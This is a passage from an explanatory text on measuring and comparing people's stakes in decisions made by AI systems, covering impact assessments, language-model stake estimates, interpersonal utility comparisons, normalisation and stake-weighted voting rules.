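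A severity rating should not be used as a person's weight, because it includes the number of people affected, which already counts when the system adds up their votes. Scale and reversibility describe what happens to each person, so they belong in that person's stake. Suppose one group of 1,000 people would lose 2 points each and another group of 10 would lose 100 points each. The total losses are 2,000 and 1,000 points, a ratio of 2 to 1. If the developer multiplies each person's loss by the size of the group and uses the result as a voting weight, the totals become 2,000,000 and 10,000, a ratio of 200 to 1.

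The *level of exposure* in HUDERIA, the proportion of a group that a system harms, is more useful for estimating stakes. If a benefits model would wrongly cut payments to 30% of low-income claimants, and each of those affected would lose 50 points, a claimant known only to have a low income has an expected stake of 15 points.

HUDERIA doesn't prescribe a formula for combining its criteria, so teams can use numerical scores, risk matrices or written rules. To weight votes by a rating such as "high", someone has to convert it to a number, and whether they choose 5 or 50 may matter more than anything else in the assessment.

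The EU AI Act will make a similar exercise compulsory for some organisations. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for most kinds of high-risk system used by public bodies or private providers of public services, and for certain credit and insurance systems. It usually doesn't cover a private employer that uses AI to screen CVs. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must identify the categories of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. This gives a developer a list of groups and harms, but not a measure of how much each person is affected.

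Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this duty among those postponed to December 2, 2027. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, notes that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But organisations can refer to their data protection assessments in it, and EDRi worries that this could narrow it to data protection risks. A narrower assessment might miss other harms, such as a claimant being unable to pay rent after a wrong decision.

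Because these frameworks focus on harm, they tend to understate how much is at stake for people who would benefit, such as claimants whom a faster system would pay sooner. Under HUDERIA, assessors are supposed to record positive effects too, but the risk ratings cover only adverse ones. An assessment that lists many harms and no beneficiaries probably has this problem. A single rating for everyone in a large and varied group is another warning sign.

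### Predicting stakes with a language model

A developer can also describe each person to a language model and ask it to estimate that person's stake in the decision. This is inexpensive and can cover people who never answered a survey. Tests of related abilities suggest that models are better at describing broad patterns than at measuring how much a decision would affect someone.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues gave four models descriptions of people from 64 countries and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, which had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question. Errors were largest for the least satisfied people.

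The models also gave too little weight to how free people felt and too much to unemployment and poor health. Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted nearly the same slope in both. A developer who relied on them to estimate the value of a cash payment would probably understate it for people in poorer countries.

Powdthavee repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models. The models reproduced much of the broad pattern, including the greater variation among poorer people, but the spread of their predictions within income groups was 24% to 60% smaller than the real spread. Ordinary regression also understated the spread, because a single best guess can't reflect differences that people's descriptions don't reveal.

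Shrinkage of this kind could reverse a weighted vote. Suppose two people have real stakes of 2 and 10, and a model halves each one's distance from the midpoint of 6. The estimates are then 4 and 8, which reduces the ratio between them from five to one to two to one. In an 80–20 split, the minority wins only if its members have more than four times as much at stake per person, so this error would make it wrongly lose. A developer can check for the error by surveying a random sample of people and comparing the spread of their answers with the spread of the model's estimates.

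Predicting how people are doing is also easier than predicting what difference a decision makes. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested this on clinical trials, which compare patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted the difference in outcomes between the two groups from descriptions of the trials. Its squared error was 57% lower than the error from guessing the average effect for every trial, and still 46% lower when Koyun hid the treatment from the model. Knowing the treatment therefore removed only about 20% of the error the model made without it. It reduced the error of two smaller models by about 8%, and a model trained directly on trial records did slightly worse when it knew the treatment.

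The 20% figure probably understates Claude Sonnet 5's knowledge of treatments, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the type of drug. The model's prediction also changed direction 86% of the time when Koyun swapped which group got the treatment. However, some results may have been in a model's training data. Koyun could rule this out for only 217 comparisons with one of the smaller models, too few to settle the question. The trials also measured average effects on groups, which are easier to predict than effects on individuals.

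A developer can borrow Koyun's method by having a model estimate a person's stakes twice, once with the options described and once with them hidden. If the estimates hardly change, the model is basing them on the kind of person described rather than on how the decision would affect her.

Alexander and Kling asked six models how a household should vote on the question about river quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at a cost of $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000. When they asked it in an earlier round for the most a household should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Asking the same question in two ways makes contradictions like this easy to find.

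The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded sensibly to the price and the size of the improvement, but their advice implied values about four and six times the human averages. These values rose roughly two- to fivefold as income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, whereas studies of people usually find a less than proportional increase. The high values aren't necessarily mistakes, because the models were advising households rather than predicting their answers. But a developer who used these values to measure households' stakes would give richer households even more extra weight than the households' own answers would.

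### Using different sources for different parts of the estimate

A developer can use different sources for different parts of the estimate, since each is better at some parts than others. In the hospital example, Rosa is the best source on how much her health and pay matter to her. Payroll records can show what a missed shift costs, and past cancellations can show how often the software would call her in. An impact assessment may identify an interest that the hospital overlooked, such as the difficulty of finding childcare at short notice. A language model can suggest provisional figures for patients nobody has been able to reach.

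Using two sources for the same part also helps, because disagreements between them can reveal errors. If Rosa rates earlier treatment as very important but offers only $5 for it, she may be short of money rather than indifferent. If her employer's records show a smaller loss of pay than she reports, she may be exaggerating, or the records may leave out tips or overtime. The hospital should find out why the two figures differ before it averages them.

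The software shouldn't assign a stake of zero to people who still have no estimate. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) defines the people affected by a decision as those with positive stakes, and notes that mistakes about who has a stake can become mistakes about whose consent the decision needs. Until the hospital learns more about a patient, it can use the average for similar patients and mark the figure as provisional.

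## Comparing effects on different people

In the hospital example, Rosa has 1.4 points at stake and Tom has 1. To conclude that the decision matters more to Rosa, the hospital has to assume that a point is worth the same to both of them. This assumption is an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement about how much an outcome matters to one person compared with another. The hospital can't derive it from data about what Rosa and Tom would choose.

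### Why choices don't fix the scale

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Choices between gambles can also show how far apart the numbers are. Suppose Rosa is indifferent between a three-week wait and a coin toss that gives her a wait of either one week or eight. Her utility for three weeks is then halfway between her utilities for one week and eight weeks. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how to build a whole utility function this way for anyone who follows expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by their average utility.

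However, if a function u fits all of a person's choices, so does

u′ = a + b × u

for any number a and any positive number b. Changing a moves the whole scale up or down, which makes no difference when comparing options. Changing b stretches or shrinks the scale, which can reverse a total. Here Tom's numbers double while Rosa's stay the same:

| | Fixed appointments | Short-notice calls |
|---|---|---|
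| Rosa | 1.4 | 0 |
| Tom, original scale | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1 |
| Tom, doubled scale | 0 | 2 |
| New total | 1.4 | 2 |

Both of Tom's scales predict the same choices, including choices between gambles, so watching him for longer wouldn't show which scale to use. Yet fixed appointments come out ahead with one scale and short-notice calls with the other.

### Robbins's scepticism

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against treating comparisons of effects on different people as science. Many English economists believed that moving income from rich to poor people raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Robbins (1932) replied that this argument extends a claim about one person's preferences to comparisons between people, without evidence.

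We can find out whether A prefers one good to another by asking A or watching what A chooses. Neither method shows whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined a man who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but couldn't prove it wrong, any more than we could prove that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction.

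This establishes only that a comparison needs an assumption that choices can't verify, although many later writers have read Robbins as showing that comparisons are meaningless or that people should stop making them. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes his 1938 clarification, where he called himself a provisional utilitarian and said he found it morally revolting, in most cases, to make political calculations that don't treat people as equal. He wanted economists to admit that the assumption of equal capacity was an ethical one. In the same comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists "very slender".

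A developer can do what Robbins asked by publishing the assumption that makes one person's points comparable with another's. A system that affects both Rosa and Tom still has to choose a schedule, so refusing to compare them doesn't avoid the problem.

### Imagining a swap of positions

The economist John Harsanyi thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utility between people. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) starts with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering this requires comparing *differences* in utility, meaning how much better off the ticket would make each friend, but not *levels*, meaning how well off each friend is overall. Weighting people by how much a decision affects them also requires comparing differences, whereas giving priority to the worst off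 requires comparing levels.

Harsanyi's method is to imagine being in another person's position with that person's psychology. He writes the utility of person i as V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is the person's resources and Rᵢ lists the personal characteristics that shape how they respond to those resources. V stands for the psychological laws that connect the two, which he assumes are the same for everyone. To estimate what a lost shift means to Rosa, a well-paid manager should imagine losing it with her bills, upbringing and temperament rather than his own.

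Harsanyi admits that we know little about V and will make significant mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He points out, however, that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He thinks the method works fairly well for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, but may fail for things like enjoying very esoteric abstract art.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks we know nothing about other minds, but a weaker one to Robbins's caste member, who could claim that his caste's greater capacity for satisfaction is one of the characteristics in R. Evidence about how people respond to hunger or pain makes such a claim implausible, but when we reject it we still assume that similar responses indicate similar experiences. That assumption is reasonable for most decisions about money, housing or medical care.

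### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

Harsanyi also proved an aggregation theorem in 1955, which people often cite as a reason to add up utilities. Its first main premise is that each person's ranking of uncertain prospects and the overall moral ranking all follow expected utility theory. The second is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together, these premises imply that the moral ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

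Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. Let Rosa's and Tom's scales each run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and suppose an option gives Rosa r and Tom t. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Rosa r and Tom t, and tails gives both of them 0.
- Heads gives Rosa r and Tom 0, and tails gives Rosa 0 and Tom t.

Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so by the second premise the tosses are equally good. Let w be the moral value of giving Rosa her best outcome and Tom his worst, and let v be the value of the reverse, on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome for both and 1 is the best for both. Giving Rosa r and Tom 0 is worth wr, and giving Rosa 0 and Tom t is worth vt. The second toss is therefore worth half of wr + vt. The first is worth half the value of the original option, so that option is worth wr + vt.

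The proof doesn't determine the values of w and v. They come from a judgement about how good it is for one person to get the best outcome while the other gets the worst, and this judgement supplies the missing comparison. If someone doubles Tom's scale, halving his weight restores the original ranking. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, note that the weights depend on which utility functions represent people's preferences, so equal weights mean nothing until someone has justified the scales. Nebel describes the philosopher John Broome's view that we compare people's well-being by judging whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's.

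Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone affected. The equal chances determine how much each person counts, but the observer still has to use the imagined swap to compare life as Rosa with life as Tom.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare. They come from choices between gambles, so they partly reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Giving two people 5 units of welfare each produces the same total as giving one person 10 and the other nothing, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A system that infers utilities from risky choices could therefore add them up correctly without maximising total welfare.

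### Using health, income or capabilities as the unit

Another approach is to agree on a public unit. Health economists use *time trade-offs*, in which a state of health is worth 1/n if n years in it are as good as one healthy year. If two years on dialysis are as good as one healthy year, dialysis is worth 0.5, and a transplant that replaces four years on dialysis with four healthy years adds the equivalent of two healthy years. The method assumes that a year is worth the same whether someone has many or few left. To compare two patients, a planner also has to assume that a healthy year counts equally for both.

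In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons that use the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive as their unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this measure, someone who notices finer differences gains more from the same rise in income. That may be true, but it lets people claim larger stakes by saying they are more sensitive, much as Robbins's caste member does.

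Income is easier to check but, as the previous section explained, a given sum matters much more to some people than to others. *Capabilities*, meaning what people are able to do and be, come closer to what matters. For example, a planner could ask whether Rosa can get treatment and still keep her job. Looking at capabilities also avoids giving people less weight because they have adapted to hardship. But someone has to decide how much being able to keep a job is worth compared with being able to walk without pain, and people will disagree.

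These measures compare people's health, money or opportunities, which others can inspect, instead of their hidden feelings. They do not prove Robbins wrong, but they are often an improvement for a public benefits system, because claimants can challenge a wrong figure for lost income more easily than a wrong estimate of their suffering.

### What normalisation does to stakes

*Normalisation* means rescaling each person's scores to a common range or total before adding them up. The most common version replaces each score u with

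(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

so that everyone's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1.

With two options, normalising each person's scores by their range turns the sum into a head count. In a housing vote between 10 renters with 100 points each at stake and 90 owners with 1 point each, the renters would win by 1,000 to 90 on raw totals. After normalisation, everyone would have 1 point at stake, and the owners would win by 90 to 10.

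Karni and Weymark defend this kind of normalisation with an impartiality axiom. If two people have opposite preferences between two options, equally strong on their 0-to-1 scales, and everyone else is indifferent, neither option should rank above the other. Adding this axiom to Harsanyi's premises gives everyone equal weight. Karni and Weymark present the scale as an ethical choice to treat people as equally capable of well-being, even if they aren't.

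People with equal capacities for well-being can still have unequal stakes in a housing vote, depending on which outcomes define 0 and 1. Suppose these are the worst and best lives that anyone in the city could realistically lead, and that they are 1,000 points apart for everyone. Each renter then has 0.1 at stake in the vote and each owner has 0.001, for totals of 1 and 0.09. The renters win by the same ratio as before. A developer who believes in equal capacities should therefore normalise over a wide range of possible lives rather than over the options on the ballot.

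Two other methods are common. Normalising by *total* divides each person's scores by their sum. Normalising by *variance* subtracts the person's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures how spread out the scores are. If each person scores their worse option at 0, both methods also produce a 10-to-90 ratio in the housing vote. They differ when there are more options. The table shows the gap between a person's best and worst options under each method. Ana and Ben are from the previous section, and Finn is new.

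| | Range | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| Ben (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Finn (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 2.45 |

Normalising by total gives Ana half as much influence as Ben over the choice between the first and last options, just because she also likes the second. Normalising by variance gives Ana and Ben equal influence but gives Finn more, because he has a score in the middle, which makes his scores less spread out. These differences have nothing to do with how much the choice between the first and last options matters to each person. Normalising by range is the most defensible of the three methods here, but it still removes any difference in stakes between people.

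Extreme options also distort comparisons based on range. Suppose someone adds a third housing option that would leave each renter 900 points worse off than their current worst option, but that the owners consider only as bad as their own current worst. The renters' range grows from 100 to 1,000, so each now has only 0.1 at stake in the original choice. Their total falls from 10 to 1 while the owners' stays at 90, even though the renters' original loss has not changed.

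Normalisation also affects how to interpret guarantees about voting rules. Researchers measure a rule's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the option the rule picks. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah let voters mark the places in their rankings where their preference drops sharply, which reveals how strongly someone prefers one restaurant to another. They also make the usual assumption that each person's utilities sum to 1. Low distortion under that assumption doesn't guarantee that the rule protects renters, because the assumption has already removed most of the difference between their stakes and the owners'.

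Using a median avoids comparing people but has a similar drawback. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) discusses ways to summarise how much money each person would need to pay or receive after a policy to be as well off as before it. The paper makes a case for considering the median alongside the average, which can hide inequities and be sensitive to extreme values. In the housing vote, however, the median person is an owner with 1 point at stake, and the result would be the same if each renter stood to lose a million points.

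### Decisions that a rough comparison can settle

Sen proposed *partial comparability*, a position between exact comparison and none. It involves setting limits on how much a unit of one person's welfare could be worth in units of another's, then seeing which decisions stay the same for every value within those limits. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as a possible way to handle the difficulty of comparing people.

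Suppose one of Tom's points is worth between half and twice as much as one of Rosa's. Tom's stake of 1 is then worth between 0.5 and 2 of Rosa's points. Her stake of 1.4 falls within that range, so the comparison doesn't show which schedule is better. It would favour Rosa if her stake were 3, and Tom if hers were 0.4. With these limits, a comparison between two people favours one of them whenever that person's stake is more than twice the other's.

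The same method works for groups. In an 80–20 split, the four-to-one threshold from earlier assumes an exact comparison. If the majority's points could each be worth between half and twice as much as the minority's, there are three possibilities:

| Stake of a minority member, as a multiple of a majority member's | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | The majority wins |
| Between 2 and 8 | Not settled |
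| More than 8 | The minority wins |

Each low-income student in the admissions example has ten times as much at stake as each high-income student, so the grant information stays. Counting the high-income students' points double would raise their total only from 80 to 160, still below the low-income students' 200. In the housing vote, an owner's point would have to be worth more than 11 renter's points to change the result. Even if the owners had the tenfold capacity for satisfaction that Robbins's caste member claimed, their total would be 900, against 1,000 for the renters.

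These limits are cautious because they allow for everyone in one group having larger units than everyone in the other. If the errors vary randomly from person to person, many will cancel out and the comparison will settle more decisions. Errors that affect a whole group, such as low-income people understating their losses because they have adapted to hardship, won't cancel out.

Partial comparability can also settle choices between several options. In the earlier three-way choice, the grant information could go at the top of an answer, go at the bottom or be left out. If one of the high-income students' points is worth r of the low-income students' points, the totals are 200 for the top, 198 + 64r for the bottom and 80r for leaving it out. Putting it at the bottom is best whenever r is between about 0.03 and 12.4, a range that covers almost any plausible comparison.

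When a decision is still unsettled, the developer can look for better evidence, offer people separate settings or fall back on equal votes. Choosing the midpoint of the range and reporting one exact total would hide that the result depends on a guess.

### Systems that learn from comparisons and ratings

The rescaling problem applies to AI systems that learn what people want from their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) describes a common model in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility and β measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher utility. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their β leaves every prediction unchanged.

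The formula used in preference training sets β to 1 for everyone. Suppose one rater picks answer A over answer B 95% of the time in repeated comparisons, and another picks B 73% of the time. A developer who fitted the formula to each rater separately would get a utility gap of about 2.9 for the first and 1 for the second. The developer couldn't tell from the data whether the first rater cares nearly three times as much or answers more carefully.

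*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a US heart transplant system, described by six measures such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. After about 40 questions per person, an algorithm estimated the weight each participant gave each measure. The researchers scaled each participant's weights to sum to 1 and then averaged them across participants, which gave 0.37 to life years gained and 0.28 to waiting-list survival. In simulations on 2019 data, a policy optimised for these weights achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy.

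Zilberstein and colleagues also scale weights so that the squares of each participant's weights sum to 1. For one person, this is equivalent to making the weights themselves sum to 1, but averages across people can differ. Suppose there are only two measures, and one participant cares only about the first while another cares equally about both. If each participant's weights sum to 1, the average weights are 75% and 25%. If the squares sum to 1, the first measure's share of the average weight is about 71%. This difference could change a close decision even though neither participant's preferences have changed.

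Giving participants equal influence is reasonable here because they were judging what the system should do for other people. The life years and survival rates reflect the patients' stakes. Equal influence would be less reasonable if half the participants were waiting for a heart and choosing between policies that affected their own chances. The same scaling would then give a patient whose life depended on the policy no more influence than a healthy academic.

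Numerical ratings show how strongly people prefer an outcome as well as which outcome they prefer, but people may use the same scale differently. Normalising each person's ratings would reduce this problem but also remove real differences in stakes. A developer can do better by asking everyone to rate a few outcomes unrelated to the decision, such as a night without sleep or a week of flu, and using the gap between those ratings as the unit. This assumes that the gap matters about equally to everyone, which won't be exactly true, but it is a much weaker assumption than that everyone has the same stake in the decision.

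### The case against aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers should have each system follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in that system, instead of targeting humanity's combined preferences. One of their reasons is that what people tell a developer may not measure their welfare. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers leaves out the writers' claims. Similarly, averaging raters' judgements of an image that demeans a minority will miss the harm if most raters don't notice it.

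This part of the criticism supports weighting by stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people a harm affects most directly, who also tend to know more about it. When people seriously disagree, they think a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

Their more fundamental objection is that even one person's preferences may be incomplete, because some options are too different to rank, and comparing preferences across people is harder still. Utility theory can't justify such comparisons, so the justification has to come from ethics. They accept some comparisons, for instance that avoiding a severe illness should count for more than avoiding the inconvenience of a mask. They also worry about power, since a small group of people would have to decide how to weigh everyone's preferences.

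A defender of aggregation can reply with Harsanyi's theorem. If a system ranks every prospect consistently and respects unanimous preferences, it behaves as if it gave each person a weight, whether or not anyone chose the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that the system has to rank everything. They are right that it can leave some options unranked, but it often has to act anyway, and then someone loses out. Partial comparability fits their view better than exact weights do, because it lets the system leave options unranked when the evidence can't support a ranking.

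Later work gives some support to aggregation in narrow domains, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are less opposed to it. Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum was too simple to describe how people trade off the six transplant measures. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in words, the weighted sum correctly predicted 82.3% of their 130 answers to new questions. The best result from language models that also read the explanations was 79.2%, or four fewer correct answers, so the weighted sum did about as well as the alternatives. This suggests that numbers can describe one person's priorities reasonably well, but the test didn't involve comparing one person's gains with another's.

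Negotiating standards also requires comparing effects on different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that no one can reasonably reject. To decide whether a renter's objection to losing a home is more reasonable than an owner's objection to losing a view, someone has to judge which loss is worse. Some methods from bargaining theory avoid this comparison. The mathematician John Nash's solution multiplies people's gains over what they would get without an agreement and picks the option with the largest product. Doubling Tom's scale doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. But the method works only if some option benefits everyone, and people who are comfortable without an agreement can hold out for more.

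Negotiation may be more useful for setting the limits of a comparison. Renters and owners who can't agree on exactly how to compare their losses might still agree that a point from either group is worth at most five from the other. Under that rule, the owners' total in the housing vote could be at most 450, so the renters would win.

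## Turning stakes into weights

Once a developer knows roughly how people's stakes compare, the simplest way to use them is to hold a vote and weight each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. If the stakes are accurate and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total welfare wins.

### Why a weighted vote finds the larger total

A *weighted majority rule* is a vote between two options in which each vote counts according to the voter's weight. Suppose a group chooses between X and Y, and each person's weight is the gap between her scores for the two options.

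1. Each person who votes for X would gain her stake if the group chose X instead of Y, so the weighted votes for X add up to everything these people would gain.
2. Each person who votes for Y would lose her stake, so the weighted votes for Y add up to everything these people would lose.
3. X wins if the gains are larger than the losses, which is the same as saying that X has the larger total.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a slightly more general version, in which a concave function can first give extra weight to the worst off.

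The result depends on people voting for the option that is better for them. If someone with 10 points at stake votes for the wrong option, the margin moves by 20 points, because one side loses her 10 and the other side gains them. Weighting therefore makes it more important that the people with the largest stakes understand the options.

### Why voting cycles disappear

With three or more options, equal votes can go round in a circle, which political scientists call the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a hospital has three ways to run its waiting list, and three patients score them as follows:

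| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Kim | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 6 |

The next table shows the results when the patients vote on two options at a time, with each patient's vote weighted by their stake in that pair.

| | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins, 2 to 1 | B wins, 3 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins, 2 to 1 | B wins, 10 to 4 |
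| C against A | C wins, 2 to 1 | A wins, 10 to 5 |

With equal votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option loses to another. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins.

With weighted votes, B wins whatever order the votes are held in, because the option with the larger total wins each vote. If B's total is above A's and A's is above C's, B's must also be above C's.

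Brighouse and Fleurbaey trace such paradoxes to majorities with small stakes that overrule minorities with larger ones. In the vote between A and B, Ines and Kim have 1 point each at stake and outvote Jonas, who has 3. The same thing happens when separate referendums produce a package that everybody likes less than the opposite package, as in Angell and Huseby's example, where three proposals all fail. Weighted votes can't produce such a package if the effects of the proposals add up, because a package that was better for everyone would have a larger total.

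In the earlier three-way choice about the grant information, giving each student one weight for all the options led to the wrong result. Using one weight per person can also bring cycles back. Suppose all of Ines's scores were half as large, and each patient's weight were the gap between their best and worst scores. The weights would be 5 for Ines, 3 for Jonas and 4 for Kim, so any two patients would outvote the third and the cycle would return.

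### Why hold a vote at all?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake gives the size of a person's interest but not its direction, so a planner can know everyone's stakes well enough to calculate weights without already knowing which option is best.

*The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) gives the example of a community that votes on which of two sites to use for a new park. A planner can see from a map that people who live near one of the sites have more at stake than people who live equally far from both. But the planner has to ask the neighbours whether they want a park nearby or would rather avoid the noise, because the map doesn't show their preferences.

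The reply is less convincing when the planner can guess the direction too. For example, a planner can guess without a vote that students who can't afford college want to hear about grants. A vote is still a useful check on that guess, and holding one treats people as entitled to speak for themselves, but it may not change the decision.

Sometimes the size of a stake depends on its direction. Suppose that people near the park who welcome it would typically gain 2 points, while those who oppose it, such as nurses who work at night and sleep during the day, would typically lose 10. The planner doesn't know which kind of neighbour Priya is until she votes. Azrieli's analysis implies that the planner should count her vote as 2 if it is for the park and 10 if it is against. His best rule adds up the average gains of the people who vote for an option and compares that total with the total average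 losses of the people who vote against it. A developer can therefore weight votes knowing only the average stakes for each kind of person, as long as the averages are right.

Once the weights are fixed, nobody can gain by voting against her own interests when there are only two options. The harder problem is that people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes before the weights are fixed.

### Counting stakes twice

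Suppose one person gains 3 points from X, and two people gain 2 points each from Y. There are four ways a developer might add this up:

| | For X | For Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Votes multiplied by stake | 3 | 4 | Y |
| Gains added up | 3 | 4 | Y |
| Gains multiplied by stake | 9 | 8 | X |

The last row is a mistake. The gains are already 3, 2 and 2, so multiplying them by the stakes squares them, and X wins even though Y does more good.

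Weights belong on votes, rankings and normalised scores, because these leave out how much a person has at stake. For example, if the developer rescales everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, each of the three people gains 1 point from their favourite option. Multiplying by the stakes then restores the original 3 to 4.

Squaring stakes favours small groups with large stakes. In an 80–20 split, it lowers the stake each minority member needs for the minority to match the majority from four times a majority member's stake to twice. If each minority member has three times as much at stake, the minority's total is 60 against the majority's 80, so it should lose, but multiplying by the stake a second time makes it win by 180 to 80.

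Developers can easily count stakes twice when different teams handle different steps. One team might recruit extra people from the most affected group because they have more to lose, and another might then give each of their answers more weight for the same reason. Ratings can also reflect stakes already, if people give extreme answers only when an outcome matters a lot to them. To check, a developer can double one person's stake in a test dataset and rerun the whole calculation. That person's contribution should double, and if it quadruples, the calculation is counting stakes twice.

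### The housing vote

Flanigan and colleagues based the housing vote in the previous section on a debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about letting developers put up taller buildings to create more affordable housing. The renters could lose their homes, and the owners worry about their property values. As before, each of the 10 renters has 100 points at stake and each of the 90 owners has 1.

If every vote counts equally, the proposal fails, so the owners keep 90 points and the renters miss out on 1,000. Weighting votes by stake reverses the result. Flanigan and colleagues think many real decisions are like this, including mask rules, which matter most to people with weak immune systems, and spending on wheelchair ramps or public transport.

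The best total here is about 11 times the total under equal votes. A rule's distortion is the largest this ratio can get, and for equal votes it has no limit, because the ballots would be the same if each renter had a million points at stake. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a rule that approved any proposal with 10% support would fail just as badly when the other 90% had the large stakes. Flanigan and colleagues show that every *deterministic* rule, one that always gives the same result for the same ballots, has unlimited distortion if it uses only people's rankings of the options.

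### How much weights help with many options

With two options and accurate stakes, the weighted vote always picks the better one. Flanigan and colleagues study the harder case in which there are m options and the developer has only one stake per person. Under *plurality*, everyone votes for their favourite and the option with the most votes wins. They find that weighting these votes by stake reduces plurality's distortion from unlimited to at most m.

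The proof sets each person's score for her worst option to 0, so that her stake equals her score for her favourite. With m options, the winner gets at least 1/m of the total weight. The people who voted for it get their full stakes from it, so it is worth at least 1/m of the total stakes, even if nobody else gets anything. No option can give a person more than her stake, so the best option is worth at most m times as much as the winner.

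No deterministic rule can do much better. Suppose there are five options and four groups of 25 people, and everyone has 1 point at stake. Each group has its own favourite, and all four groups rank the fifth option second. Stakes show how much each person has to gain but not how much she likes her second choice, so the same ballots and stakes are possible whether that option is as good as everyone's favourite, for a total of 100, or worth nothing to anyone. A rule that picks it might get a total of 0, while a rule that picks one group's favourite might get 25 when 100 was possible. The best possible guarantee is therefore a ratio of 4, which is m − 1.

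Stake weights give most other deterministic rules no guarantee, because those rules can pick an option that nobody ranks first. With four options, for example, the Borda count gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. If 50 people rank the options A, C, D, B and another 50 rank them B, C, D, A, then C wins with 200 points to 150 each for A and B. But if everyone cares only about getting their favourite, C is worth nothing to anybody, and weighting changes nothing because everyone has the same stake. Flanigan and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, and that the winners in typical elections may have many first places.

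This matters for AI because standard preference training orders answers by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. Giving each rater one weight therefore can't guarantee a good result when there are many possible answers. Using separate weights for each pair of options would correct the Borda count. Each option's score would be the weighted votes for it minus the weighted votes against it, added up over all its rivals. For each rival, that difference equals the gap between the two options' total welfare, so the option with the highest score also has the highest total welfare. In the example, people who get nothing from either C or D have no weight in that comparison, and C no longer wins.

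Lotteries give better guarantees than deterministic rules when each person has one weight. Flanigan and colleagues use a rule called Stable Lottery, which picks the winner either completely at random or from a *stable lottery*. A stable lottery randomly draws a small group of options in a way that makes it unlikely that many voters prefer any given outside option to everything in the group. With stake weights, the rule's distortion grows at most in proportion to the square root of m, the number of options. The distortion of any lottery that ignores stakes grows at least in proportion to m. For 100 options, the square root of m is 10 and m is 100, although each bound also includes a constant factor.

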